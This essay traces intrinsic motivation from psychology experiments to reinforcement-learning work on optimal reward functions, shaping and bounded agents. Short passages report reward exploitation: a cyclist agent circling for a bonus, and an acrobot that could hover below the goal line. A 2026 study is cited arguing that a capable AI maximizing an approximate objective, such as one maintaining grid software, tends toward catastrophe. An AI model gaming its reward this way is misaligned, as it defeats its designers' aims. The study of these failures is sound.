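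Deci found signs of this in 1971, when students he had paid to solve puzzles tended to lose interest once the money stopped. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate for drawing, surprised others with one afterward, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about half as much free time drawing as the others did. Lepper and his colleagues called this overjustification. A child who expects a prize may conclude that she is drawing for the prize, and then has no reason to draw without one. The surprise certificate didn't reduce drawing, which fits this explanation.

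Behaviourists were sceptical, and both sides turned to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments in 1994 and found no general harm from reward. The only negative effect, a small one, came from promising people a tangible reward simply for doing a task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with 128 experiments, in which promised tangible rewards reduced how much people later chose to do the task. The reduction was about 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for taking part, 0.36 when it was for finishing and 0.28 when it was for doing well. Praise raised this free-choice activity by 0.33 standard deviations.

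Part of the disagreement was about dull tasks, which can hide an effect because people have little interest in them to lose. When Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce separated dull tasks from interesting ones in 2001, they found harm on interesting tasks if the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. They still found no harm from rewards for doing well. The two camps therefore agree about the children with the felt-tip pens but still disagree about rewards for good work.

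### What computer scientists borrowed

Hull's theory was the easiest to turn into a program. A robot can monitor its battery and temperature and receive a reward whenever one of them moves back towards a safe level. Barto notes that many designers have built robots this way. In reinforcement learning, the value function plays the role of secondary reinforcement. The energizing role of drives has mostly disappeared, since reward affects which action an agent chooses and not how vigorously it acts. Later researchers have given drive reduction a more rigorous mathematical form.

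Programmers borrowed from Berlyne the idea that surprise can be rewarding. Barto and Şimşek's *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* revisits a simulation in which the critic rewards unpredicted changes in light and sound. The agent is in a playroom, a five-by-five grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that control music and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on, which takes a sequence of 14 actions. The reward is proportional to the error in the agent's prediction, so the agent repeats an event until it can predict it and then moves on, much as an animal tires of a new object. But the reward keeps growing with surprise, which leaves out Berlyne's idea that too much novelty is unpleasant. Jürgen Schmidhuber's work, which rewards an agent for improving its predictions rather than for being wrong,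 comes closer to Berlyne's idea that a moderate level of novelty is best.

Reinforcement learning researchers treated White's competence as a collection of reusable skills. When an agent in a simulated playroom first happens to turn on the light, it starts learning how to do so from anywhere in the room, and this skill later helps it reach the toy monkey. Barto and Şimşek accordingly define an intrinsic reward as one that helps an agent learn to solve a wide class of problems rather than a particular one.

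Deci and Ryan supplied the vocabulary of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, but programmers mostly left out autonomy. As a result, a simple agent cannot reproduce the felt-tip pen experiment, in which many of the children were less keen to draw after the certificates stopped than they had been at the start. Suppose drawing has an intrinsic reward of 0.3 and a certificate adds 1. The agent's estimate for drawing rises towards 1.3 and, when the certificates stop, falls back towards 0.3. Because the estimate approaches 0.3 from above, the agent should never be less keen to draw than it was at the start. The agent would lose interest as the children did only if the certificates changed the intrinsic reward itself, or the agent's beliefs about why it draws.

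Psychologists have since begun testing the programmers' ideas on people. In 2021 Alexandr Ten, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues let volunteers choose freely among learning tasks of different difficulty, one of which was impossible to learn. The volunteers used their success rate to avoid tasks that were too easy, but the models that best predicted their choices also included learning progress, or how fast their performance was changing. Gershman cites an experiment with four- and five-year-olds in a room with pencils fixed to the wall, some within easy reach and some that required a jump. Most children who were asked to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to play were more likely to jump.

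People don't always manage their curiosity well. Alireza Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) had volunteers search for rewards in an environment where one part led at random to one of many images. Volunteers who expected to find a better reward somewhere kept returning to that part, even though they could learn nothing useful from its randomness. A model based on novelty-seeking predicted this behavior better than models based on seeking surprise or information.

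## The optimal reward problem

Psychologists showed that monkeys will work at a puzzle for its own sake, but they had no way to calculate how large a reward for play should be. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) framed the question as a search in which evolution chooses among reward functions, and asked which one makes a learning animal fittest.

### Choosing a reward by its results

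Their definition has five ingredients:

- A is the agent, including its learning rule, its step size and how often it acts at random. Only its reward function is left open.
- R is the set of reward functions the agent could have.
- P is a probability distribution over the environments in which the agent might live.
- h is a history, the complete record of what one agent observed and did during its life.
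- F(h) is the fitness of that history, a single number.

The optimal reward function r* is the member of R with the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Here ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for agent A acting in environment E and learning from reward r. The expectation 𝔼 averages over the environments the agent might be placed in and over the random events during its lifetime.

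Suppose the bush's corner on the three-by-three grid varies from one newborn forager to the next. We give a thousand foragers a reward of 1 for eating and count the berries each one eats in its life. Then we repeat this with another thousand that also get 0.1 for entering a neglected cell. If the first group averages 40 berries and the second 55, the second reward function is better, regardless of how much reward each group collected.

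The optimal reward problem involves two searches, one inside the other. The outer search compares reward functions over many lives, and in the inner search, each agent learns during its own life. A reward for standing in the north-east corner would help only foragers born with a bush there, so the outer search favours rewards that are useful in most environments, such as a reward for eating. Each forager learns where its own bush is during its life and stores this in its value function.

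*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a dissertation supervised by Singh and Lewis, replaces evolution with a human designer who builds an agent for one environment. The two versions are equivalent because a single environment can begin with a random draw that determines where the bush is.

One member of R is the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent for exactly what adds to its fitness, such as 1 per berry. Since R contains this reward, the best reward in R must do at least as well on average over environments, though it may do worse in a particular one. This is true by definition and doesn't establish how much an agent would gain from a different reward, if anything. Singh and his colleagues therefore ran experiments to see how large the gain could be.

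### Hungry and thirsty

The first experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps in them. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners vary from one agent to the next. Eating removes hunger for one time step. Drinking removes thirst for longer, because thirst returns with a probability of only 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent can't eat.

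Each agent used Q-learning for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers were enough to define a reward function. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1, and this one was best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row has the most influence on its behaviour. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so it increases a hungry agent's total reward by about 0.4, starting immediately. Without the penalty for thirst, the agent would have to learn the value of water from meals that come only after a walk to another corner.

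In the bottom row, the agent gets more reward for a meal if it is thirsty afterwards, which looks perverse. But it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it gets the 1.0 only if thirst happens to return just as it eats. The agent can't control this, and the average reward for a meal is about 0.55.

All the reward functions that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but those agents spent too little time eating.

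The fitness-based rewards were a stronger baseline than a reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else. Singh and his colleagues allowed any two values, as long as steps without hunger got the higher one. Rewards that gave 0 for hungry steps did very poorly, presumably because they did little to encourage exploration. The agent's table starts with entries close to 0, so if every hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it tries the others.

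### Opening boxes before there is food

Thirst is a bodily need, even if it adds nothing to fitness here. The second experiment was a search for a reward for something closer to play. The grid is the same, except that two corners contain boxes. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. A closed box contains food, which escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat while the box is half-open. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals.

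In the constant condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the step condition, they lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food until after step 10,000. During the first half of their lives, these agents could not raise their fitness, but they could learn where the boxes were and how to open them.

The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and on the state of each box. Out of 54,000 reward functions, these were the best in each condition, as Singh and colleagues reported in 2010:

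| State of the agent and boxes | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

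In the constant condition, the best fitness-based reward was 0.7 for having just eaten and −0.005 otherwise. In the step condition, the values were 0.5 and −0.01.

Both winning reward functions encourage the agent to open boxes. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box is still negative, but it is 0.04 higher than the reward for any other hungry state. Because the task never restarts, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the difference matters. Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the first 10,000 steps and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. At that point, agents with the fitness-based reward had to start learning that boxes contained food.

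Singh and his colleagues expected play to be more striking in the step condition. But in the reward tables, the incentive to open a box is larger in the constant condition, where opening a second box raises the reward from −0.05 to 0.2. Perhaps a small incentive is enough when no meals compete with it.

The best rewards also changed how the agents ate. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close, whereas agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate more. As in the first experiment, agents could overdo this. With some other reward functions, they kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

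### Why shaping is not enough

Programmers could already add helpful rewards through reward shaping, but this can go wrong if they choose the extra rewards carelessly. Sorg describes a simulated cyclist that got a bonus for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe form of shaping in 1999. They gave each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and added a bonus F for moving from s to the next state s′:

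F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that γ is 0.9, the middle cell of the forager's southern row has a potential of 1, and the south-east corner has a potential of 2. Stepping east into the corner gives a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Stepping back gives a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. With discounting, the round trip is worth 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19. The forager would get the same total by bumping into the southern wall twice, so it gains nothing by going in circles.

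On any longer path, the potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels when it leaves. After n steps, the total bonus is γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, and the second is the same whatever the agent does, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

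Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent gets the same benefit without a shaping bonus if each of its initial Q-values for a state s is higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, this agent and one that receives the bonus update their Q-values by the same amounts, and they behave alike under almost any standard rule for choosing actions. Shaping therefore helps the agent early on, but later experience overwrites its effect.

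A head start doesn't help much in the step condition, where the agent has to keep opening boxes for 10,000 steps without finding food. The extra value would wear off, as the forager's entry for the stripped bush did. With the winning reward, an agent can open a box, wait for it to close and open it again, and it gets the extra 0.04 each time. Potential-based shaping can't give a net reward for going round a loop like this.

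Singh and colleagues also make a more general objection. Preserving the best policy is useful if the agent will eventually learn it, but most agents in the boxes experiment didn't live long enough to do so. Their success depended on how much they ate along the way, and a reward with a different best policy could help them eat more.

The experiments didn't test this objection fully. With the agents' discount rate of 0.99, a potential of 0.5 in every state gives a bonus of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 per step. The best fitness-based reward in the constant condition gives exactly this value for a hungry step, so it already included the simplest possible shaping. The searched reward still beat it. But Singh and his colleagues didn't try a potential that depended on the state of the boxes. In the constant condition, where food is available from the start, a well-chosen potential might have produced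 much of the same gain.

Sorg later proved that general reward functions can express preferences that potential-based shaping can't, such as a preference for one of two equally long routes between the same two places. He also found that shaping does just as well when the agent's only weakness is that it plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward on one scale

The search found the rewards for eating and for opening boxes in the same way, by counting meals. Singh and colleagues took this as support for their view that the two kinds of reward lie on one continuum, ordered by how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

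Their own examples don't fit this scale very well. In 2009 they called the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. But in the constant condition, an agent can eat on the next step after opening a box, while after drinking it must walk at least five steps to the food. By directness alone, opening a box would be the more extrinsic of the two. Opening a box is remote from eating only in the first half of the step condition.

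*What are intrinsic motivations?* (2011) also draws the contrast in evolutionary terms, but in a way that fits the labels better. Extrinsic motivations guide the learning of behaviour that directly increases fitness, while intrinsic motivations lead an animal to acquire knowledge and skills that increase its fitness later. Drinking restores the agent's body, and playing with boxes before there is any food teaches it a skill. The boundary still isn't sharp, because a first drink also teaches the agent where the water is. Singh and his colleagues seem right that the difference is one of degree, but how directly a behaviour serves fitness is probably only part of that difference.

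### What the experimenters chose

The idea of playing with boxes came from Singh and his colleagues, not from the search. They let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage such play, and they chose which values to try after some experience with these environments. They also set the probability of a box closing so that visiting both boxes would be worthwhile. A box takes ten steps to close on average, which is longer than the best route between two boxes. In a later foraging experiment, the winning reward gave far more weight to trying neglected actions than to eating, but they had also supplied the feature that rewarded neglected actions.

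This limits what we can learn about evolution from the experiments, though it doesn't make the results circular, since the search could have set the penalty for thirst or the incentive for opening boxes to zero. The experiments show that a reward for play can increase fitness in an environment where play is useful, and how large that reward should be, but not how evolution would come to base a reward on boxes rather than on anything else an animal can sense.

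The experimenters had to restrict which reward functions they considered because the search took so much computation. Testing 54,000 reward functions for 200 lives each takes 10.8 million lives, even before trying different learning settings. If the reward could also depend on which of the 36 cells the agent was in, the seven numbers in the table would become as many as 252. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, say that finding the true optimum is usually intractable and that they were looking for good rewards rather than perfect ones. Later researchers have developed faster searches. Computation is still a problem in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), which applies the idea to rewards written as code and tries to reduce the number of training runs.

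Booth, Knox and colleagues returned to the hungry-thirsty problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They divided the task into episodes of 200 steps and trained Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes on each of 5,196 reward functions. They ranked the reward functions before and after changing one of the agent's settings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 when they changed the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the step size from 0.25 to 0.05.

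With a discount rate of 0.99, the same as in the original experiment, the best reward was −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every other step. It contains no penalty for thirst, so by the original definition it is a fitness-based reward. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the new agents had 400,000 steps of practice instead of 75,000, and the available values allowed a thirst penalty of 0.05 but not 0.04. Still, the advantage of penalizing thirst looks fragile. Booth and her colleagues also tested 107 reward functions written by human experts on agents with neural networks. For two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 gave 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

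This is consistent with the definition, which makes the optimal reward depend on the agent. Sorg likewise found that the best reward for a simulated fisher could change when only the length of its life changed. A winning reward therefore can't be read as a fact about the environment alone. The 0.04 penalty is evidence about thirst in that grid for a particular kind of learner with a particular amount of time.

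Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning to write rewards for the task, and 53 per cent submitted one that did not encode it properly. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being both, which made the best policy to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. Most participants had judged how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up. In another study of the same task, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 participants were better at picking workable rewards when they could see how well each candidate agreed with human preferences.

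Singh and his colleagues had accepted Sutton and Barto's advice that people who write rewards by hand should specify only what they want done. An automatic search is less likely to make the participant's mistake, because it would score each reward by the number of meals the agent ate and reject one that kept the agent at the water. But it can reject a reward only for failures that occur in the environments it uses. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that when agents were given a free action that reset their needs, those with a reward found by search learned worse than those trained on the task reward alone.

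## Why a limited agent can do better with a goal that is not its designer's

In the boxes experiment, agents rewarded for opening boxes ate more than agents rewarded only for eating. It seems odd that an agent would do better at a task by pursuing something else. Sorg notes that an agent too limited to maximize one reward will generally be too limited to maximize others, so changing the reward isn't an obvious fix.

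Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a limited agent can serve its designer's goal better when given a different reward, if that reward makes up for whatever the agent does badly. For example, a bird that can't remember where it has looked for food can still search well if it likes going where it hasn't been for a while. On this view, designers should often give limited agents such a reward, and the best one depends on the limitation.

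### Six ways to build an agent

A designer has to choose the agent's reward and also its other settings, such as how it learns, how far ahead it plans and what it remembers. Sorg and colleagues consider two options for the reward: the designer's own, or the best one in some larger set. They consider three options for the other settings: the designer's usual ones, the best that the available computing power allows, and the best possible with no limits at all. This gives six agents:

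| | Usual settings | Best affordable settings | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Best available reward | D | E | F |

The designer scores all six on the same objective, whatever reward they learn from. Moving right along a row can't lower the score, because the designer is choosing from a larger set that still contains the earlier choice. Moving down a column can't lower it either, for the same reason. Therefore:

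A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F

A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F

B ≤ E

These inequalities hold by definition, and any of them could be an equality. The main claim is that E does strictly better than B in many environments, so a well-chosen reward recovers some of the performance lost to the agent's limits. Sorg and colleagues couldn't test this directly, because finding the best settings within those limits is usually intractable. They compared A with an approximation of D instead, which leaves open whether better settings for A would have helped as much.

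They also conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate reward. The printed conjecture is that E and F do not differ, but their reason is that unbounded agents can already maximize the designer's reward. Since E is bounded, the argument must concern C and F, the two unbounded agents, and Sorg's dissertation states the claim for those two. If E and F were equal, a good reward could raise any bounded agent to the level of an unbounded one, which the experiments did not show.

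With this correction, the conjecture is almost true by definition, because the unbounded settings include every possible way of choosing actions based on past observations. Whatever F does is one of those ways, so C can do it too. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about evolved tastes by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels.

### The bird that kept looking in the same place

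The clearest example is a bird on a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the three rows, so the bird can change rows only in the western column. There is a worm at the eastern end of one row, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the eastern end of one of the other two rows, chosen at random. The bird can tell where it is, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm in its own cell, but it can't see worms anywhere else. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

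Suppose the bird has just eaten at the end of the top row. The new worm is equally likely to be in the middle row or the bottom row. The end of the middle row is closer, five moves away, so the bird should look there first. If the worm is there, the bird eats it on the sixth step. If not, the bird needs five more moves to reach the end of the bottom row and eats on the eleventh step. The average is 8.5 steps, the same as after a meal in the bottom row. After a meal in the middle row the average is 9, so the best possible bird eats about once every 8.7 steps. To do this, it only has to remember which row ends it has checked since its last meal.

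The bird in the experiment has no such memory. It counts how often each action in each situation has led to each result, treats these frequencies as probabilities, and uses them to plan far ahead. At first it knows of no food, so all plans look equally good and it wanders at random. Eventually it finds a worm, say at the end of the top row.

That cell will now stay empty until the bird has eaten somewhere else. The bird's model can't represent this, because its predictions depend only on what the bird currently observes. If the bird has entered the cell four times and found a worm once, the model predicts a one in four chance of a worm on the next visit. Each time the bird steps out and back in and finds nothing, the estimate falls, first to one in five and then to one in six. But it never reaches zero, and the bird has no experience of food anywhere else, so it keeps returning to the same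 cell.

Singh and colleagues gave each bird a life of 10,000 steps, and Sorg and colleagues repeated the experiment over 200,000:

| Bird | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms per step over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 1.086 | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 60.51 | 0.0060 |
| Best reward found | 408.70 | 0.0745 |
| Tracks which ends it has checked | – | 0.1153 |

With the designer's reward of 1 per worm, the bird typically eats one worm and then gets stuck, averaging fewer than two worms even over 200,000 steps. Planning with this model is much worse than not planning.

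The best reward combines eating with a bonus for actions the bird has neglected:

reward = 0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the bird's choices.

A bird that steps in and out of one cell repeats each action every two steps, so c is 2 and the bonus is about 0.49 per step. A tour of all three row ends takes 16 moves, so c is 16 and the bonus is about 0.93 per step. The bonus therefore draws the bird away from the empty cell and towards the other row ends, one of which has the worm. The bird's model is as wrong as before, but the bonus outweighs its false predictions.

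Potential-based shaping couldn't have done this, because it leaves the best plan unchanged. Under the bird's model, the best plan is to try the same cell again.

In the long run, the bird with the bonus eats at about 65 per cent of the rate of one that tracks which ends it has checked. Part of the shortfall probably arises because the bonus also rewards useless actions the bird has neglected, such as walking into walls. Providing the missing memory is better when the designer can do so, and this grid would require very little. In larger worlds, tracking what the agent needs to know can take far too many resources, and a bonus is a substitute that takes few.

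### Short plans and wrong models

In another experiment, the bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never needs more than eight steps: six to move between the ends of the top and bottom rows, one to eat and one to receive the reward for eating. A bird that plans three steps ahead often sees no reward in any of its plans, so it chooses at random. The bonus for neglected actions makes its search more systematic.

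Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, it did no better than the designer's reward, because an agent that doesn't plan can't use any reward. It also did no better at depth 8 or more, where the designer's reward already produced the best behaviour. At the depths in between, the gain was large, and in some cases the better reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

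Another experiment used birds whose model fails in one part of the world. In the Dark Room world, the worm alternates between the two eastern corners, and the middle of the grid has two dark cells that the bird can't tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps entering the dark room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

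The searched reward could include a term for model error, a running average of the gap between whether an outcome happened (1 or 0) and the probability the model gave it. Averaging lets the term distinguish an inaccurate model from chance failures. Each move in this world has a one in ten chance of failing. If the model has learned this, the error is 0.1 when a move succeeds and −0.9 when it fails, which averages zero over many moves. But if the model gives the bird an even chance of leaving the dark room to the north or south, and the bird keeps leaving to the north, the error is 0.5 each time and doesn't average out.

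The best reward weighted eating at 0.267, model error at −0.963 and trying actions the bird had rarely taken at 0.047. The bird learned to avoid the dark room and walk around it. The penalty for model error is the reverse of the playroom simulation, where the agent was rewarded for prediction errors. The small bonus for rare actions is there because every part of the model is poor at first, and a bird that only avoided errors might never improve the model.

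In the Windy world, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and any move in the fan's cell fails 95 per cent of the time. The bird's model assumes that where it lands doesn't depend on where the worm is, so it can't learn how the fan works. With the designer's reward, the bird tries to push through. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward in each world and then tried each reward in the other world too. They also tried a rounded version with weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05. The results, in worms per step, were:

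| Reward | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that goes around the obstacle | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The rewards transfer well, which supports the idea that they compensate for a weakness in the bird and don't just fit one map. But the two worlds are very similar. Each has one obstacle that the model gets wrong and a longer route around it. If the only way to the food led through the dark room, a heavy penalty for model error could keep the bird from reaching it.

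The last experiment used the acrobot, a standard problem that Sorg and colleagues hadn't designed. The acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint and has a motor only at the joint between the links. The agent has to swing the tip above a line, and the designer wants it to do this 50 times in as few steps as possible. The usual reward is −1 per step. The agent was a Q-learner that divided positions and speeds into bins and shared its value estimates between similar situations.

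The best reward was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, where height runs from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. It beat the usual reward at every resolution except the coarsest, where the agent had only two bins per dimension. At many resolutions, changing the reward helped more than changing the resolution. This is some evidence that better settings wouldn't have helped as much as a better reward, although resolution is only one of the settings.

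The height reward has a flaw. An arm that held its tip just below the line would earn nearly 0.4 per step for as long as it stayed there, whereas crossing the line ends the attempt. The agents in the experiment finished sooner than before, so they evidently didn't exploit this, and the motor may be too weak to hold such a position. A more capable machine could earn more of the same reward by holding its tip there than by finishing.

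### Better rewards or better planning

A separate reward is hard to justify if the same effort would make the agent a better planner. Chess programs, for example, have long compensated for short lookahead by scoring the position at the end of each line of play. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) compares this method with changing the reward.

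They proved that scoring the last state is equivalent to potential-based shaping, since shaping bonuses cancel everywhere except at the two ends of a path. If the score is the last state's true value, meaning the best return still obtainable from there, it fully corrects for the short lookahead. This weakens the planning-depth experiment as an argument for a different goal, because a designer who knew the true values could have closed the gap and kept the original reward, though designers usually don't know them.

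Most practical planners also make errors before they reach the last state, because they can only sample a few of the possible outcomes. Sorg and colleagues tested two such planners in small mazes with pits that sent the agent back to the start. One simulates many possible futures, and its early simulations include bad moves into pits, which make good routes look worse than they are. A reward can undo an error made halfway along the route because it applies at every step, but a score for the last state can't. Both planners came close to the best possible behaviour at every depth tested when they used rewards found by search, and did worse with scores for the last state, even when those scores were the true values.

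These comparisons don't count the time it takes to find the reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call it weak mitigation when an agent does better with some other reward than with the designer's, however long that reward took to find. They call it strong mitigation when an agent that spends part of its computing time looking for a better reward does better than one that spends all of it planning with the designer's reward.

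They tested this in a five-by-three foraging world. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the agent did better by planning less far ahead and spending some of the time searching for a reward. With more time, it did better by only planning, and a planner that looked 11 steps ahead behaved optimally. In a larger world, with a sampling planner that had a correct model, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds. When the planner had to learn the model, searching for a reward did better at every setting they tried, partly because the rewards encouraged exploration and so improved the model.

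Bratman and colleagues also tried the board game Othello, with a reward that weighted each piece by which of the 64 squares it occupied. Adjusting these weights could nearly double the time per move, but the program still did better than a conventional one given the same total time.

The same effort put into planning would sometimes have done as well, but not when time was short. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because in the small foraging world the reward could include the distance to the food, which was useful information that the conventional planner didn't get. Some of the advantage may come from that information rather than from the change of goal.

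### When the agent outgrows its reward

In the planning-depth experiment, the gain from a separate reward was zero for the weakest bird, rose as the bird planned further ahead, and then fell back to zero. So although unbounded agents gain nothing from a separate reward, the gain does not always shrink as agents become more capable. An agent that is too weak to use a helpful reward now may be able to use one after an upgrade.

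Whether an agent counts as unbounded also depends on its world. Planning eight steps ahead is enough on the bird's grid but far too little almost anywhere else. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a program running inside a world that is itself a computer. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn black or white by a fixed rule. The agent occupies a finite part of the world, so however much capacity the agent has, the world is bigger.

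If the real world is like this, agent C can't be built, and designers never reach the point where the conjecture guarantees that a separate reward is useless. But a separate reward won't always help, since no reward could help the bird that didn't plan.

The conjecture also doesn't imply that an old reward becomes harmless as the agent improves. In Sorg's dissertation, for example, a simulated fisher could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1 each. It took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent didn't have enough time to profit from fishing, so the best reward made worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward did the opposite. If a designer lengthened the agent's life and kept the earlier reward, the agent would go on avoiding the food the designer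 valued most.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a much more serious version of this problem. In their model, human preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximizes a fixed approximation that scores outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In one of their examples, an AI system maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a change accepted, so it could do little damage. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable results.

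In the setting that Marklund and colleagues describe, the agent's approximate reward differs from the designer's because nobody can specify the true one. Sorg and colleagues instead assume that the designer knows the objective and deliberately gives the agent a different one. Such a designer can repeat the search for a good reward whenever the agent improves, and the agents that Bratman and colleagues built adjust their own rewards as they run. But both methods need to score the agent's behaviour by the true objective. That is easy when the objective is to eat worms, but nobody can supply the score in Marklund and colleagues' setting.

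## Natural selection as a designer of rewards

Natural selection can improve reward functions. It only requires that animals inherit these functions with occasional variations, and that some of them lead to more offspring than others. No one has to measure the results, as a human designer does when counting worms to search for a better reward.

Suppose that one forager in a thousand inherits the extra reward of 0.1 for entering a neglected cell, and that these foragers leave 10 per cent more offspring than the rest. They make up about a tenth of the population after 50 generations and about 93 per cent after 100. The extra reward spreads because foragers that have it leave more offspring, and nothing in this process represents the goal of eating well or having descendants.

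### Inherited goals and learned behaviour

David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this process in 1991. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks (Mitchell and Forrest, *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, 1993). The evaluation network took in what the agent could see, along with its energy and other internal conditions, and output a number rating how good the situation was. The action network took in the same information and output a direction to move.

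Each agent inherited its evaluation network and kept it unchanged for life. It also inherited starting weights for its action network, but these changed as it learned. After each move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one. If the evaluation had risen, the agent became more likely to make the same move in similar situations, and if it had fallen, less likely. The change in evaluation served as the internal reward. An agent that walked in a circle earned no net reward, much as with potential-based shaping.

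Agents that collected enough energy reproduced, passing on their genes with mutations and sometimes mixing them with a neighbour's. They did not pass on what they had learned. No part of the program calculated an agent's fitness, which depended on whether the agent ate, escaped and reproduced.

Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long populations lasted before dying out. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, those with learning alone came close behind, and those with evolution alone did much worse. The original article gave no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping every run at 2,000 steps:

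| Population | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, neither learning nor evolution | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, perhaps because it had so little time. An agent with full energy could make about 333 moves before it starved, so 2,000 steps may cover only a few generations. Adding evolution to learning gained 61 steps, while replacing the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules gained about 200.

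These figures are better evidence for learning than for evolved rewards. The learning-only agents inherited nothing, so selection could not have improved their evaluation networks, and they still did almost as well as the agents that both learned and evolved.

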